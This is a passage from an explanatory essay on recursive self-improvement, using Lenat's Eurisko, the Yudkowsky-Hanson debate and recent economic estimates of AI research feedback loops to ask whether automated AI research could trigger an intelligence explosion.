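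AM and standard genetic programming don't meet the first of these conditions, because neither could change its own rules or operators. Their stalls are evidence that a fixed search method makes less and less progress, but they are weak evidence about a method that improves.

Eurisko is a better example of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than human thought or natural selection, because its rules could modify the rules that modify rules. However, much of the improvement depended on Lenat. He removed bad rules every morning during the wargame work. He also spent years breaking heuristics into small slots, and this probably helped the program more than any rule it found. Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own control loop always failed.

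Nobody measured k for Eurisko, but the mathematics run allows a rough estimate. The program started with about 50 general heuristics and found 11 valuable new ones in 500 hours, or 0.22 for each heuristic it started with. A longer run might have found more, and Lenat may have counted generously. If k were 0.22, the total would level off at about 64 heuristics.

The model predicts a stall when k is that low, so the stall is little evidence about systems with a higher k. Fermi calculated that his pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. A 20-layer pile would not have sustained a reaction, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no pile could. It would also be wrong to assume that more work will strengthen a weak loop. In AutoDoG, programs wrote their own children, but the system never reached the point where better reproduction led to still better reproduction.

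Yudkowsky gave the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as another example of a weak loop. Engelbart hoped his team would build tools that helped it build better tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the tools had not sped up engineering enough to keep this going, and that when returns are sublinear, so that doubling the input less than doubles the output, the recursive version of a process is slower than the original.

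The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, disputed his suggestion that a computer gave people an advantage of perhaps 10 percent. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that people could put back into making better tools. That is the right quantity for k, but neither had measured it.

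### Whether the loop caused the stall

Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko "ran out of steam" and that Lenat could not push it further. The best objection is that no published record shows this. Lenat's last detailed paper reported growing success, and he left for Cyc about two years later. Eurisko also ran on computers that were very slow by later standards, and the circuit search alone took thousands of hours. Genetic programming produced better results whenever Koza's group had much more computing power, so a lack of it could have held Eurisko back too.

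Yudkowsky attributed Eurisko's stall to a lack of insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with calculus as his standard example. Eurisko's changes to itself were either blind or the result of simple rules, so it searched slowly, and its ability to edit its own heuristics did not help much. Most of the rule changes recorded in the March 1981 log were trivial, which supports this explanation.

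Hanson pointed out in a comment that Lenat had his own explanation, that the program had too little knowledge, and asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong. Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his essays. Hanson then wrote a post called "I Heart Cyc", which the two men included in their 2013 debate book. Hanson read the five essays as saying that a mind should generate specific knowledge from general principles and that a great deal of hidden machinery lies behind the words people use. He doubted that Lenat would disagree.

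According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of an AI system, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson called this view reasonable. If it is right, a program is less likely to pull far ahead of everyone by redesigning itself, because it would still have to acquire the knowledge. But Hanson did not think Cyc was close to success, and it held so little of common sense that he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

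Language models have since provided some support for both sides. They make much better changes to programs than random mutation does, and they know far more than Eurisko did, as Hanson and Lenat would have expected. But they learned what they know from text rather than from hand-written entries like Cyc's, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a system should produce its own knowledge. Neither result shows that the loop caused Eurisko's stall. A program with the same loop and more knowledge might have gone further, but nobody has tried it.

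### Whether later optimizers share the cause

If Eurisko stalled because its changes were blind or because it lacked knowledge, the argument from its stall does not carry over to systems built on language models. In the FunSearch experiment, random mutations levelled off, while a language model reached a full solution. Hyperagents remained better at improving agents when moved to a new subject, and Eurisko never demonstrated such transfer as clearly.

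Like the early systems, the later ones also work within a fixed evaluator and tend to make their easiest gains first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how these limits could interrupt self-improvement. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the evaluation group METR, and his co-authors expect AI to help much more with some parts of training a model than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that later stall.

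Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process becomes instantaneous, the run still takes 50 hours, which is only twice as fast. A self-improvement loop may look self-sustaining at the start, but it weakens as the other process takes up more of the total. This limit applied to the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini, which accounted for only a small share of the training time. Hardware can also limit gains, since no algorithm can make a routine more than twice as fast if it already uses half of a chip's capacity.

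Narrowness is a weaker protection than the argument assumes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Recursive improvement requires only the narrow ones to feed back into research. A system could therefore keep getting better at optimizing AI software while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

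### Estimates of the software feedback loop

Whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself depends on its strength. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment and treated it as open. In his post *New report*, he inferred from the continued growth of human ancestors' brains that additional brain size was bringing larger and larger benefits, presumably because the wiring had improved. This evidence is indirect, because larger brains did not improve the evolutionary process that produced them.

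Economists have tried to measure the loop more directly using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose that algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient raise an AI system's capabilities by 0.8 percent, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.5 percent. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries can also directly make the next ones easier or harder. Progress accelerates without outside help if the strength of the loop and this direct effect add up to more than 1.

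Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI had helped engineers since the launch of coding agents, they estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent. They called the calculation rough and added that the figure had been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

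Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which roughly corresponds to k. Feedback would then multiply the growth from additional researchers and chips by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

This is a middle case that Yudkowsky did not expect to last. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or take off when applied to itself. He thought progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. The present figure doesn't refute his view, because people still do part of the work.

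The prospects look different if AI systems take over all AI research. Better software then adds directly to the workforce, because halving the computing power a program needs lets twice as many copies run on the same chips. Economists use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so r takes the place of k.

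In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The estimates came from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who blamed flawed data and models for much of the disagreement among experts. The value of r depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency improves by 1.5 to 10 times a year, though these do not all cover the same parts of the process or the same scale of training. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.4 at the lowest estimate and 2.1 at the highest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of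 AI progress* adds that better data may account for most of the measured gains. If so, new algorithms account for less than researchers had assumed.

Even with a high r, the need to run experiments could hold the process back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far research labour can replace computing power. If researchers need both in fairly fixed proportions, millions of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. However, researchers may learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments.

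Simulation was a similar bottleneck for genetic programming, because better proposals could reduce the number of simulations but not remove the need for them.

Chan and colleagues name other obstacles, including tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that can take three months or more. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of splitting up research and recombining the results could also delay runaway growth, even with millions of automated researchers.

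Some forecasters account for such limits and still expect a large acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. They called these figures guesses.

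Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also suggest stronger reporting and auditing for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. A rule of this kind would not cover a system like Koza's, but it could cover an equally narrow one that was very good at improving training algorithms.
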